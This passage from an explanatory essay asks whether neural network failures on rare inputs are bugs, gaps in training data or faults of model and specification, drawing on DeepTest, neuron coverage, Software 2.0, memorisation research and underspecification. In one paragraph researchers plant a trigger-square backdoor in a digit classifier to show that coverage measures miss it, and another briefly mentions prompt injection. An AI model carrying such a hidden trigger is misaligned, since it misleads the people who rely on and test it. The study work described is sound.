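(θ̂ᵢ − θₜᵢ)² ≤ λ · MSE

where θ̂ᵢ is the human driver's angle for picture i, θₜᵢ is the network's angle for the altered picture, and MSE is the network's mean squared error on the unaltered pictures. The tester chooses λ. The angles are on a scale where 1 stands for 25 degrees. If a network has a mean squared error of 0.06 on that scale and λ is 5, the limit is 0.30, and the network can be wrong by 0.55, or almost 14 degrees, before the tool reports an error.

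The margin grows with the network's error, so a worse network gets an easier test. The test also compares the network's angle for the altered picture with the human's angle instead of the network's earlier one. The human label is therefore still the oracle, and the metamorphic relation extends it to pictures that nobody has labelled.

With λ at 5, DeepTest reported 6,339 erroneous behaviours in three networks that placed second, third and sixth in a public contest run by Udacity, an online education company. Tian and colleagues checked the reports by hand and found 130 false positives, about 2 percent. This is a good result for an automatic oracle, although it depends on their own judgments, which they described as subjective.

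The total is less informative, because nobody knows how many distinct bugs DeepTest's thousands of failures represent. One network in artificial fog accounted for 4,112 of the reports, nearly two-thirds. The count also depends heavily on λ. Across the three networks, errors in rain fell from 6,133 with λ at 1 to 63 with λ at 10, while errors in fog fell from 9,018 to 2,801. A programmer would count a booking system's failure to handle February 29th as one bug, however many guests ran into it, and the 4,112 foggy pictures may likewise reflect a single weakness. Pei and colleagues noted that, with their own tool, small changes to one failing picture can produce many more failures with the same root cause.

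### Neuron coverage and its critics

Programmers often judge a set of tests by its code coverage, the share of the program's lines that the tests run, because a line that no test has run could contain an undetected bug. For a neural network this measure is almost worthless, because every input runs through the same lines of arithmetic. In the DeepXplore experiments, ten random inputs ran all the code for each of the fifteen networks.

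Pei and colleagues therefore proposed neuron coverage, the share of a network's units that at least one test has activated:

neuron coverage = (units with an output above t for at least one test) / (all units)

The tester sets the threshold t. If 20 of the 50 units in the small vehicle classifier exceed t on at least one test picture, the coverage is 40 percent. With t at 0.75, the same ten inputs that ran all the code reached at most 33.1 percent neuron coverage, and only 0.3 percent in one large image network.

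Some evidence suggested that coverage reflected what a network does. In a digit network with 268 units, two pictures of the same digit activated about 84 units each and shared 74, whereas pictures of different digits shared only 46. When Pei and colleagues included coverage in the objective, the failing pictures differed more from their seeds in all three runs they reported. But coverage rose by little more than one percentage point, and the tool found fewer disagreements.

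In 2020, two groups of researchers questioned whether tests that raise coverage are better tests; *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2022) summarises their work. Harel-Canada and colleagues added a reward for higher coverage to a gradient-based attack on neural networks, which made the attack worse at causing failures. Yan and colleagues retrained networks on test inputs with steadily increasing coverage and found that the networks' quality did not improve.

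Yang and colleagues repeated and extended the second study. They used DeepHunter, a tool that transforms pictures at random, and collected the pictures that a network got wrong. If coverage identifies useful tests, retraining on the pictures that raised coverage should produce a better network than retraining on those that left it unchanged. The difference was not statistically significant on any of the eleven measures of quality. This is a poor result for a measure meant to guide testing, though it does not prove that the two groups are equally useful.

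They also found that attacks using gradients caused significantly more errors than DeepHunter. This is weaker evidence against coverage than it seems, because DeepHunter chooses its changes at random, while a gradient attack calculates which changes are most likely to cause errors. The comparison did not include any tool that combines coverage with gradients, as DeepXplore does.

One reason for these results is that whether a unit activates is a poor guide to how the network behaves. Usman, Sun and colleagues (2022), in *An Overview of Structural Coverage Metrics for Testing Neural Networks*, note that nearly every test activates nearly every unit, and that behaviour varies with the size of the units' outputs. With the threshold at zero, they measured 100 percent coverage on a test set containing only one kind of digit. They also trained a network with a backdoor, so that a small white square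 in the corner of a picture made it read any digit as a 7. It was right on 98.6 percent of clean pictures and 10.4 percent of those with the square. But replacing up to a tenth of a clean test set with pictures containing the square did not increase neuron coverage, at any threshold, in a way that would have revealed the backdoor.

Finer measures did rise. Some divide the range of outputs that each unit produced on the training data into bands and count how many bands the tests reach, and others count outputs beyond that range. Most of the measures that rose use the training data as their reference, so they reflect how unfamiliar an input is. *Corner case data description and detection*, by Ouyang and colleagues, also uses this kind of comparison. It adapts surprise adequacy, a measure of how far an input's activity inside the network departs from that of the training data, to recognise corner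 cases without generating every possible one.

Neuron coverage also depends on the chosen threshold, t, whereas a line of code has either run or not. Li, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding Deep Learning Model in Image Recognition via Coverage Test*, found that coverage for the same network and test set varied widely with t. In a 54-layer network, it fell from 99.95 percent at a threshold of 0.3 to 20 percent at 0.9. In a 7-layer digit network, it fell only from 83 to 64 percent, so the deeper network had higher coverage at 0.3 but lower coverage at 0.9. A tester therefore cannot use a coverage figure to decide when to stop, because its meaning changes with the threshold.

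Defenders of coverage have two replies. The first is that coverage-driven tools find different failures from gradient attacks, so a tester who used only gradients would miss them. Yang and colleagues found that retraining against the attacks did not repair these failures. This is a sound argument for using several tools, but failures that left coverage unchanged were about as useful for retraining as those that increased it, so the benefit may come from the random transformations and not from coverage. The second reply, from Usman and colleagues, is that regulators of safety-critical systems are more likely to adopt coverage measures because they resemble those already used for ordinary software. That may well be true, but regulators could also trust a measure without good reason because it is familiar.

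### How far the analogy holds

DeepXplore's disagreements and DeepTest's rule about rain don't depend on neuron coverage, so the view that corner cases are bugs can hold without it. A harder question for this view is whether the rest of a programmer's routine also works for networks.

A bug can usually be traced to a mistaken line of code that somebody wrote, such as one that always gives February 28 days. Pei and colleagues attribute a network's errors to biased training data, to overfitting, in which a network learns accidental details of its examples, and to underfitting, in which it learns too little from them. People choose the data and the design of the network, but nobody wrote a rule that a darker road bends to the right. The definition of a bug that Kohli and colleagues use avoids this difficulty because it covers only behaviour, but this also means that calling a corner case a bug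 does not tell an engineer what to change.

The analogy is weakest when it comes to locating the fault. The programmer could trace the rejected booking to one line, but thousands of weights contribute to a wrong steering angle, and none of them is wrong by itself. Sometimes an engineer can trace the error to the data instead. In one DeepXplore experiment, researchers relabelled 30 percent of the handwritten 9s in a training set as 1s and trained a network on the result. They generated inputs that this network classified as 1 and a network trained on correct labels classified as 9, then looked for the most similar training images. This correctly identified 95.6 percent of the corrupted examples, but it required the second network, which an engineer with a corrupted dataset would not normally have.

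The difference in specification between learned and ordinary software is one of degree. Much ordinary software also lacks a complete specification, and some rules for networks are exact enough for a computer to check. Kohli and colleagues show a picture of a sloth that a network classifies as a race car after a change of at most 0.0078 in each pixel. The rule that such a small change must not alter the answer is a good specification for that picture. But such rules cover only part of what people want. A network that always steers straight ahead satisfies the rule that rain must not change the steering angle, but it can't follow a bend. Tian and colleagues considered a full specification for a self-driving car infeasible because it would mean writing down the logic of a human driver.

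A failure is often easier to reproduce in a network than in a conventional program, because the weights stay fixed after training and the same input should produce the same output. One of the networks that DeepTest examined also used information from the previous 100 pictures, so a tester would have to replay those too. Training is harder to reproduce, because it starts from random weights and usually takes the examples in random order. Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2025) warn in *Fault Localisation and Repair for DL Systems* that retraining can give varying results. When they searched for alternative repairs, they trained every candidate ten times and averaged the scores. An engineer who adds data, retrains once and sees a failure disappear cannot tell whether the data or chance removed it.

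A programmer can also read a patch and work out which inputs it will affect. Anyone who knew the calendar could have predicted that the leap-year patch would go wrong in 2100. An engineer cannot work out how retraining on a thousand foggy pictures will change a network by looking at the pictures. The new network may handle all fog, or only the kind that a Photoshop filter produces, and its answers on sunny roads may change too. DeepXplore and DeepTest both reported better accuracy after retraining on the failures they found, but average accuracy does not show which inputs the correction covers. Editing a few weights directly would be closer to a patch, though the engineer would still have to find out which other inputs the edit affects.

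The last part of the routine is making sure that the fault stays fixed. Regression tests work for networks much as they do for programs, but more needs retesting, because retraining can change every weight, whereas a patch leaves the other lines of code as they were.

Kohli and colleagues acknowledge that no number of tests can guarantee correct behaviour on untested inputs, so they also work on formal verification, which tries to prove that a network meets a specification for every input in a given set. One technique, interval bound propagation, replaces each input value with a range and calculates the range of outputs that each layer could produce. Suppose a brightness value can lie between 0.4 and 0.6, two units each pass it on unchanged, and a final unit subtracts one from the other. The result is always 0. But the technique keeps only each unit's range, 0.4 to 0.6, so it calculates a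 range of −0.2 to 0.2 for the result. This is enough to prove that the result is always below 0.3, but if the specification requires a result below 0.1, the network meets it and the technique cannot prove it.

When such a proof succeeds, it gives more assurance than most programmers have about their patches. But it covers only what someone has managed to specify. An engineer can ask for a proof that tiny changes to a given picture won't change the system's answer, but has no way to write "recognises every pedestrian" as a condition on pixels.

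### Bugs in the code that trains a network

Some faults in deep learning systems are bugs in the ordinary sense. Humbatova and colleagues published a taxonomy of them in 2020, using posts on the programming site Stack Overflow, projects on the code-sharing site GitHub, and interviews. A programmer may choose the wrong loss function, leave out a layer, set the wrong size for the training steps, or prepare the input data incorrectly. Often the program runs without crashing but produces a network that performs badly.

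Suppose a programmer wants a network to sort pictures into ten kinds but chooses a loss function meant for yes-or-no questions. The right remedy is to change the line that names the loss function and retrain the network on the same pictures, rather than add more pictures. Both the code patch and the retraining are needed, because the patch has no effect on the network until somebody retrains it. This repair differs from the usual cure for a corner case because the data stay the same.

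These bugs are hard to study. Kim and colleagues began with an existing collection of 58 faulty deep learning programs and kept only the nine whose faults they could reproduce and whose published fixes helped. They added faults that they or earlier researchers had deliberately put into working programs, then compared fault-locating tools on 22 cases. The main score was recall, the share of known faults that a tool identified. The best of the older tools, which look for warning signs during training or check a program against fixed rules, averaged 0.31. GPT-4, a language model OpenAI released in 2023, averaged 0.84.

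GPT-4 had some advantages in this comparison. It typically listed six or seven possible faults per program, and a longer list is more likely to include the right one, although a larger share of its suggestions was also correct. One of the researchers matched its answers to fault types by hand. The real faults all came from public Stack Overflow posts, which may have been in its training data. Still, the gap is large, and it makes sense that a model trained on a lot of code would be good at spotting common mistakes in it.

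The study also found that a fault in a training program seldom has only one repair. Kim and colleagues started from each faulty program, changed one setting at a time, retrained, and kept the most promising versions for further changes. They found an average of 69 alternative repairs that performed at least as well as the known one for faults that people had inserted, and 28 for real faults. In one real case, the accepted fix changed an activation function, the rule that turns a unit's total into its output, and the search found 92 other repairs. When they counted the alternatives as correct, the best older tool's recall rose to 0.61 and GPT-4's to 0.91. These results complicate the bug analogy, because there may be no single faulty line even when the fault is in the code.

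An engineer can often, but not always, tell a code fault from a corner case by how widely the errors spread. Kim and colleagues chose faults that lowered a network's overall performance, while a corner case can leave the average almost unchanged. But suppose a program trims every wide photograph to a square before passing it to the network. Most cars would fit in the square, but long trailers seen from the side would lose both ends. The errors would be rare and confined to one kind of vehicle, just as if the training data had too few side views of trailers. Collecting more of those views would not restore the missing ends, because the program would trim the new pictures too.

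## The view that corner cases are gaps in the training data

In *Corner case data description and detection*, Ouyang and colleagues liken corner cases to bugs, as DeepTest does, but write that corner cases in deep learning concern data distribution more than system architecture. In their view, developers should therefore include the inputs that caused errors when they retrain a network, rather than patch it as they would ordinary software. They state this in their introduction and do not test it. They also concede that nobody can generate every corner case for training.

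### The dataset as source code

The best-known argument for this view is Andrej Karpathy's *Software 2.0* (2017). Karpathy, who led Tesla's work on AI, compares training a network to compiling a program. In ordinary software, a programmer writes source code, and a compiler translates it into a binary, the file of instructions that the machine runs. For a network, he argues, the source code is the dataset plus the architecture, training is the compilation, and the finished weights are the binary. When a network fails on rare inputs, its developers add labelled examples of those inputs rather than writing code to correct the outputs.

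Karpathy counts both the dataset and the architecture as source code, but he concentrates on the dataset because architectures were becoming standard and most of the remaining work was collecting, cleaning and labelling examples. That may well describe how developers spend their time, but it doesn't show that architecture plays no part in failures, since teams that use the same design also share its weaknesses.

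Training a network is only loosely like compiling a program. A programmer who adds a rule for February 29 to the booking program can count on the binary containing that rule. Adding one picture of an overturned truck to the training data changes the average loss only slightly, and the weights may not move far enough to change the network's answer even for that picture. A compiler also rejects many mistakes in source code, whereas training runs without warning on contradictory data, such as identical photographs with opposite labels.

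A dataset can also be faulty without having a gap. Stanford DAWN's *Using Provenance to Debug Training Data for Software 2.0* (2018) discusses datasets that people label with hand-written rules because labelling each example would take too long. Rules for recognising street addresses, for instance, may suit one country's format and do very badly on another's, so the wrong labels are concentrated in one part of the data. Collecting more foreign addresses and labelling them with the same rules would add more wrong labels. The cure is still to change the data, but the engineer has to correct the rules first.

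### The argument applied to language models

Boyd Kane's essay *Beliefs that are true for regular software but false when applied to AI* (October 2025) extends the argument to chatbots such as ChatGPT. Kane argues that their bad behaviour usually comes from the combined effect of large parts of the training data, not from a faulty line that a specialist could find and repair. Nobody can find the cause by reading the data, because one popular dataset has about 11 trillion words and would take a person more than 85,000 years to read. Developers can retrain on more data, but they can check only some of the prompts that users might type, so the behaviour may return on a prompt that nobody tried.

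In a Hacker News discussion reproduced on the site frontpage, several programmers objected that Kane's essay made ordinary software sound more reliable than it is. Kane had written that a bug, once fixed, will not come back, and one commenter replied that regressions are extremely common. Another pointed out that sound code can still be vulnerable because of the platform it runs on or how it was installed. Kane defended his statements as generalisations and cited a footnote about regression tests. These objections narrow the contrast between bugs and network failures, but they don't address the claim about data.

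One commenter reasonably objected to that claim, arguing that a language model, its training and its data can all be fine when a chatbot makes an error. Chatbots usually choose each word partly at random, using probabilities that the network calculates, so even a good model will sometimes choose a bad word. A programmer can make such choices rarer by changing the code that picks the words. *Karpathy* (Trencseni, 2025) summarises a later talk in which Karpathy describes language models as "Software 3.0", with the prompt as the source code. A developer can also sometimes stop an error by rewriting a chatbot's standing instructions, without new data or weights.

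Kane anticipates part of this, noting that some bad behaviour comes from a reward model, a second network that scores answers during training, and some from prompt injection, in which somebody plants instructions in text the model reads. He replies that a reward model also learns from data, and that prompt injection works only because of data. But by that reasoning, data causes everything a network does, including its correct answers. The architecture and the training settings affect every output too. The claim is useful to an engineer only if it means that changing the data would remove an error more reliably or cheaply than changing something else.

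### Rare inputs in an average

A stronger case for the data view comes from the arithmetic of training. Suppose an engineer sorts all inputs into kinds, such as cars from behind, pedestrians and overturned trucks. Let p_g be the share of inputs that belong to kind g, and R_g the average loss on that kind. The average loss over everything is then

R = Σ p_g · R_g

If 50 pictures in a dataset of 1,000,000 road pictures show an overturned truck, a network that misses every one of them adds 0.005 percentage points to its error rate. If it is right on 99 percent of the other pictures, its overall accuracy is 98.995 percent.

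An ordinary test would probably not reveal the problem. The chance that 10,000 pictures drawn at random include no overturned truck is

(1 − 0.00005)^10,000 ≈ 0.61

or 61 percent. If the test set does include one, missing it lowers the score by 0.01 percentage points. For a network with 99 percent accuracy, the score on a test set of that size varies by about 0.1 points from one random draw to the next, so nobody would notice.

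The same arithmetic applies to training, which uses a more finely graded loss. Suppose the network gives the correct label a probability of 0.01 on the trucks and 0.99 on everything else. With the vehicle classifier's logarithmic loss, the loss is about 4.6 on each truck picture and about 0.01 on each of the others. The engineer can collect 5,000 more pictures of overturned trucks, or keep the original 50 and multiply the loss on each by 101.

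| Training set | Trucks' effective share | Trucks' part of the average loss | As a share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 trucks in 1,000,000 pictures | 0.005% | 0.00023 | 2% |
| 5,000 trucks added | 0.50% | 0.023 | 70% |
| The original 50, each weighted 101 times | 0.50% | 0.023 | 70% |

Before the change, perfect answers on the trucks would have lowered the average loss by only about 2 percent. After the change, they would have lowered it more than any other improvement could.

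Adding pictures and reweighting existing ones give the same total loss at the start, but they can lead to different networks. The reweighted set still has only 50 truck pictures, which a large network can memorize. Once their loss is close to zero, multiplying it by 101 leaves it close to zero, so further training does little to improve the network on trucks it has not seen. The 5,000 new pictures show other trucks, from other angles and in other weather, so the network is less likely to memorize them one by one.

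Reweighting the existing data can still greatly improve accuracy on the groups a model handles worst. *The Pitfalls of Memorization* (Bayat, Pezeshki and colleagues, 2024) reports results on Waterbirds, a dataset of land birds and water birds that mostly appear against matching scenery. Ordinary training reached 97.3 percent accuracy on average but 72.6 percent on the worst group. GroupDRO, an algorithm that gives more weight to whichever group has the highest loss, raised accuracy on the worst group to 86.5 percent but lowered the average to 90.2 percent. It needed no new pictures, but someone had to label each training picture with its group.

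The formula shows that training gains little from correcting an error on a rare kind, but not that the network makes such an error. An overturned truck still has wheels and a cab, and a network that has learned those from upright trucks may recognise it without training on any overturned ones. The formula also assumes that the kinds have already been listed. An engineer who groups all overturned vehicles together may never notice that the network recognises cars on their sides but misses trucks.

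Adding training examples changes the training distribution but not how often each situation occurs on the road. Suppose overturned trucks make up 0.005 percent of the cases a network meets on the road, and 5,000 extra examples cut its error rate on them from 100 to 10 percent. This raises its accuracy on the road by 0.0045 percentage points. If the retrained network also does 0.005 points worse on everything else, its overall accuracy falls. An engineer who still prefers it has to judge that missing an overturned truck is worse than an average mistake. That is very reasonable, but the judgment is based on views about crashes rather than on the data.

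### Why one example can matter

A single rare kind of example has little effect on average performance, but a dataset may contain thousands of such kinds, which together are common. Engineers call them the long tail. Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, used the long tail to explain why large networks often fit nearly all their training labels, including wrong ones, and still do well on new pictures. Standard theory had treated such fitting as harmful.

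Feldman models each class as a mixture of subpopulations, such as one species of bird photographed in foliage. A long-tailed dataset contains some of these only once. If the network cannot work out the label of such a singleton from the other examples, it can get it right only by memorising it. He defines the memorisation of example i as

mem(i) = Pr[correct on i, trained with i] − Pr[correct on i, trained without i]

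where the probabilities allow for the randomness of training. If 95 in 100 networks trained with a picture classify it correctly, but only 15 in 100 trained without it do, its score is 0.80.

Whether memorising a singleton pays depends on how common its subpopulation really is. In a dataset of n examples, a subpopulation with a frequency of about 1 in n will turn up again, and the memorised example is likely to help when it does. A far rarer outlier will almost never return. The difficulty is that one sighting looks the same in both cases, so a learner that wants the lowest error has to memorise the outliers too. Feldman proves that

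error ≥ lowest possible error + τ₁ · (number of singletons the network gets wrong)

on average, where τ₁ is the expected frequency of a subpopulation that has appeared exactly once.

Feldman's example has 50,000 subpopulations and 50,000 training examples. The frequencies follow Zipf's law, under which the second most common kind is half as common as the first, the third a third as common, and so on. About 17 percent of the examples are then singletons, and τ₁ is about 0.47/50,000. Multiplying the number of singletons by τ₁ shows that getting them all wrong adds about 8 percentage points to the error. With ten equally common classes, guessing would get a tenth of them right, which reduces the increase to about 7 points, the figure Feldman gives. The lowest possible error is about 15 percent, so not memorising would raise it by nearly half.

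This result is encouraging for the data view because one example can turn an unreliable subpopulation into a reliable one. It assumes that a network's answer on one member of a subpopulation tends to match its answers on the others, which Feldman calls coupling. He shows that coupling holds for some simple learners and argues that deep networks are likely to behave the same way.

Feldman and Zhang, in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why* (2020), tested the theory on real pictures. They trained 4,000 networks on CIFAR-100, a set of 50,000 small training pictures in 100 classes, and gave each network a random 70 percent of the data. Each picture was therefore in the training set of about 2,800 networks and missing from about 1,200, and they compared the two groups. This let them estimate every score without training separate networks with and without each example, which would have taken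 millions of training runs. They also trained 4,000 networks on handwritten digits and 2,000 on ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs.

Feldman and Zhang then looked for pairs in which a memorised training picture raised the accuracy on one test picture of the same class by at least 15 percentage points. They found 1,015 pairs in CIFAR-100 and 1,641 in ImageNet, but only 35 among the digits, which vary much less. The CIFAR-100 pairs involved 888 test pictures, almost 9 percent of the test set, and 774 of those depended on a single training picture. When they removed the 964 training pictures that appeared in pairs, accuracy fell by 2.46 percentage points, about as much as when they removed 11,000 pictures at random. Nearly all the loss was on the 888 test pictures, where accuracy dropped from 72.1 to 45.4 percent.

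This is good evidence that some errors are literally gaps in the data, since they depend on whether a particular picture is there. But the effect is narrow. In most pairs the two pictures look very similar, and the strongest effects nearly always came from near duplicates or photographs from the same series, which Feldman and Zhang treat as an accident of how people collected the data. More than four-fifths of the pairs showed weaker effects, and most of those were not from the same series. The networks had also memorised about 18,000 of the CIFAR-100 pictures by the same standard, but only about one in twenty of these belonged to a pair. Under the theory, many memorised pictures should be useless, though a test set of 10,000 pictures is also too small to show what every rare example is good for.

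### What later work found about memorising

Researchers have since tested the theory on other data and measures. *An Empirical Study of Memorization in NLP* (2022) was the first to test it on language tasks, and the survey *Memorization in deep learning* (2024) cites results on text as part of the evidence for it. *Long-Tail Theory under Gaussian Mixtures* (2023) compared a deep network with a linear model too simple to memorise rare examples. Under the theory, removing the most memorised examples should eliminate the deep network's advantage, but it narrowed the gap only slightly. Another survey, *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025), says it is unclear how far the theoretical results extend to typical datasets.

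*APEX* (2026) distinguishes unusual but valid examples in the tail, where more data can reduce the uncertainty, from noisy ones, where it cannot. Both get high memorisation scores, so an engineer who collects more pictures like the ones that are hard for a network may spend much of the budget on blurred or mislabelled pictures.

Memorising can also get in the way of learning. Bayat and colleagues describe a task in which 90 percent of the cows stand on grass and 90 percent of the camels on sand. A network learns the background first, because it is the easier clue, and gets the exceptions wrong. If the pictures have no other distinguishing details, the network must then learn the animals to get the exceptions right. If each picture has its own accidental details, the network can use them to memorise the exceptions instead. The training loss goes to zero, but the network still mistakes a new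 cow on sand for a camel. Memorising one exception doesn't help with the next, because the details that identify each one are random. A network can therefore fit a handful of added corner cases perfectly and still fail on the next one of the same kind.

Language models show a related pattern. *Diagnosing Memorization in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning, One Token at a Time* (2025) scored how much the models' written reasoning relied on memorised material, and found higher scores on rare versions of a task than on familiar ones. Correct answers had a higher average score than wrong ones on familiar versions (0.392 against 0.356), but a lower one on rare versions (0.443 against 0.468). These gaps are small, and the paper's score is different from Feldman's.

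*Random Label Prediction Heads for Studying Memorization in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) measured memorisation by how well a network could predict random labels for its training pictures, and found no correlation with Feldman's scores. The paper argues that Feldman's score measures generalisation directly, because it depends on how well a network would do without the picture. On that reading, a high Feldman score marks a picture that the rest of the training data does not cover. This fits the data view, though "memorisation" may be the wrong name for what the score measures.

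This view can extend to corner cases in the engineer's old sense, where several unusual conditions occur together. In *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition*, Zhou, Ma and Ge (2025) studied inputs that combine rare features. They proved that, in a simple linear model, an input containing t features, each seen exactly once in training and never together, has an expected loss of at most σ²t, where σ² measures the random error in the training labels. With three rare features and a σ² of 0.01, the expected loss is at most 0.03. An engineer would then need examples of each unusual condition but not of every combination, which matters because twenty parameters have more than a million corners.

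Zhou and colleagues then gave networks three handwritten digits to add up, with 9 as the rarest digit. A network that processed each digit separately before combining the results could add combinations it had never seen, provided it had seen each digit often enough. A network that processed all three images together did much worse. They got a similar result with characters that each appeared only once in training, where the first design also had to memorise its examples. Both designs had the same training data, so how much the missing combinations mattered depended on the architecture. This is difficult to reconcile with the claim by Ouyang and colleagues that corner cases concern data more than architecture.

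### The data engine

Engineers put the data view into practice through a routine they call a data engine. They deploy a network, collect the rare inputs it handles badly, label them, retrain, and release the new version, which then encounters more rare inputs. *Andrej Karpathy (Tesla)*, Full Stack Deep Learning's notes on a lecture he gave while at the company, describes a division of work between "2.0 programmers", who label the data, and "1.0 programmers", who maintain the tools that flag likely labelling mistakes and suggest what to label next. Labelling is slow, and people have to revise the labels repeatedly, because lane lines differ around the world and even traffic lights can be ambiguous.

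The routine depends on finding rare inputs among millions of ordinary ones. At a rate of 50 per million, a set of 100 million pictures contains about 5,000 overturned trucks, but no team could look through the whole set. Engineers can train a rough detector on the few examples they have and run it over every picture. If it finds 80 percent of the trucks and wrongly flags 0.1 percent of the other pictures, it returns 4,000 trucks and about 100,000 false alarms. Checking these by hand is tedious but possible.

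Before anyone can collect more pictures of overturned trucks, somebody has to learn that the network has a problem with them. *Software 2.0* suggests using the network's own uncertainty to choose examples for labelling. *A-Eye* recorded a case when a person took over the controls. Neither signal marks a picture for collection when the network is confidently wrong and the driver does not react. The driver at Williston did not brake, so if the car's network was confident that the road was clear, the car would have produced neither signal.

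More of a car's behaviour now depends on this routine than when Karpathy wrote his essay. Trencseni reports that Karpathy, in a 2025 talk, cited Tesla's replacement of hand-written C++ rules with vision networks as an example of Software 2.0. Engineers now have to retrain a network where they could once have patched a rule. How long they have to keep retraining depends partly on how many rare kinds of case remain to be found.

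The search also affects what the network learns. A detector trained on 50 overturned trucks finds trucks that resemble those 50, and the one in five that it misses tend to be unusual, such as a truck half hidden by smoke or lying with its underside to the camera. The engineers add 4,000 examples, test the new network on trucks from the same search, and see a large improvement, but the trucks that the detector missed are in neither the training set nor the test set.

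## The view that the model or the specification is at fault

A network's errors depend on its architecture, its training procedure and the conditions in which it runs as well as on its data, though when it misses an overturned truck, its engineers will probably blame scarce or poor data. To account for this range of causes, a 2024 extension of the taxonomy of corner cases divided the old method layer into three levels. The input level covers problems such as wrong labels, the model level covers errors that come from the network's design or from what it has not learned, and the deployment level covers differences between the conditions the network's builders planned for and those in which it runs.

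Sorting failures this way does not show that more data would not fix them, because a network that has not learned something may have lacked examples of it. Experiments where the failures change while the training data stay the same provide better evidence.

### One dataset, many networks

In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) call a training procedure underspecified if it could return many networks that do equally well on held-out data from the training distribution. These networks may behave very differently on other inputs. Engineers can't distinguish them with the usual test, so which one they get depends on something arbitrary, such as the random starting weights.

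One of their examples is a simple model of an epidemic. Early on, when almost everyone can still catch the disease, infections grow at a rate of

β − 1/D

where β is the rate at which an infected person infects others and D is the number of days a person stays infectious. Suppose the case counts show a growth rate of 0.2 per day. A β of 0.3 with a D of 10 fits them, and so does a β of 0.7 with a D of 2. Under the first pair, about 30 percent of the population is infected at the peak, but under the second it is less than 5 percent. More case counts from the same early days would hardly help to choose between the pairs. A measurement of how long patients stay infectious would settle it.

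D'Amour and colleagues looked for the same problem in deep networks by training 50 image classifiers on ImageNet. The classifiers had the same architecture and training procedure and differed only in the random seed, the number that fixes the random choices made in training. The researchers tested all 50 on ordinary pictures and on versions that a program had pixelated, blurred or otherwise spoiled. They did the same with 30 copies of a larger network. These copies started from the same weights, pre-trained on the far bigger JFT-300M collection, and differed only in the final stage of training. The table gives the average accuracy in percent and the standard deviation between networks.

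| Test pictures | 50 networks trained on ImageNet | 30 larger networks with more data |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 75.9 ± 0.1 | 86.2 ± 0.1 |
| Pixelated | 19.7 ± 2.4 | 55.5 ± 0.8 |
| Altered contrast | 9.1 ± 0.8 | 46.2 ± 1.9 |
| Motion blur | 10.0 ± 0.7 | 51.5 ± 0.8 |
| Altered brightness | 60.7 ± 0.3 | 72.3 ± 0.2 |

The 50 networks' accuracy varied more than 20 times as much on pixelated pictures as on ordinary ones. A network two standard deviations above the average would get about 24.5 percent of the pixelated pictures right, while a network two standard deviations below would get about 15 percent right. Accuracy on ordinary pictures did not reliably predict which networks would do well on pixelated ones.

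The second column partly supports the data view, since accuracy on pixelated pictures nearly tripled. But the networks were also larger, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of data from that of size. The differences between networks also persisted, and on pictures with altered contrast they more than doubled.

D'Amour and colleagues trained ten versions of a network that detects diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina, again varying only the random start of the last stage of training. The versions differed more on pictures from a type of camera missing from the training data than on the standard test. Two had almost the same calibration on the four familiar cameras but clearly different calibration on the new one. A hospital with that camera might therefore get a better network by testing all ten and keeping the best, without adding to the training set, though it would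 still need labelled pictures from the new camera for the test.

### Shortcuts

A network takes a shortcut when it relies on a feature that predicts the label in the data but not in the world. The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence* describes a network that classified photographs of skin lesions very accurately but was more likely to call a lesion malignant if there was a ruler in the picture. Rulers often appeared beside malignant lesions in the training pictures and not beside benign ones.

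Some invented numbers show why more pictures would not help. Suppose half the lesions in a dataset are malignant, and a ruler appears in 80 percent of the malignant pictures and 10 percent of the benign ones. From its appearance alone, one lesion has odds of 3 to 1 of being malignant, a probability of 75 percent. Its picture has no ruler. If rulers are unrelated to appearance within each diagnosis, the odds become

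3 × (0.20 / 0.90) ≈ 0.67

or a probability of 40 percent. A network that has learned this dataset perfectly will therefore call the lesion benign. In a clinic where nobody uses rulers, the right figure is still 75 percent. A dataset ten times as large from the original clinics would have rulers in the same proportions, so it would teach the network the same 40 percent with greater precision.

D'Amour and colleagues call this a structural failure, because a network must use the shortcut to get the best possible score. They cite a similar case in which surgeons had marked suspicious lesions with ink. The ink may have been informative in the training data because the surgeons knew things that the photographs did not show. But a network meant to help with the first diagnosis will be given photographs without ink.

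Some shortcuts are not forced on a network in this way. D'Amour and colleagues trained BERT, a language model, five times from scratch, then trained each version 20 separate times to judge how similar two sentences are. The resulting 100 networks were about equally good at the task but differed widely in how strongly they associated professions with men or women. The correlation between these associations and the real share of women in each profession ranged from 0.3 to 0.7. All the networks had the same architecture and training text, so neither determined how strongly a network would rely on the stereotype.

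Language models can also make mistakes when a problem includes irrelevant details. The Yale Review reports a study by researchers at Apple, who added such details to simple arithmetic problems. In one, a boy picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's are rather small. The total is 190 whatever their size, yet every model did substantially worse on such problems than on the originals. This may be because nearly every number in a textbook problem matters, so using them all usually works during training. The study dates from 2025, and models have since become far better at mathematics.

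### Adversarial inputs

An adversarial input is an input that someone has altered slightly to make a network fail, like the picture of a sloth that was labeled a race car. Such inputs are hard to reconcile with the data view because they can lie very close to pictures that the network classifies correctly, in regions with plenty of training examples.

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argued that networks are vulnerable because they learn real patterns that people cannot see. For a yes-or-no task, let the label y be +1 or −1, and let a feature f(x) be any number calculated from the picture. They measure

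usefulness = average of y · f(x)

robust usefulness = average of the lowest y · f(x + δ) that an attacker can reach with a small change δ

Suppose a feature that responds to the outline of a vehicle has a usefulness of 0.6, and an attacker can lower that to 0.5. The feature is still useful. Suppose another feature, which responds to faint texture, has a usefulness of 0.4, and an attacker can lower that to −0.5. The feature then points to the wrong answer. Ilyas and colleagues call the second kind of feature non-robust. Ordinary training rewards both kinds, because it measures only how well they predict the label.

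Their main experiment used CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten classes. They trained a network, then altered each training picture slightly until the network assigned it to a randomly chosen class, which became the picture's new label. A picture that still looked like a dog to a person might now be labelled "ship". They then trained a new network on these pictures and tested it on ordinary ones with correct labels.

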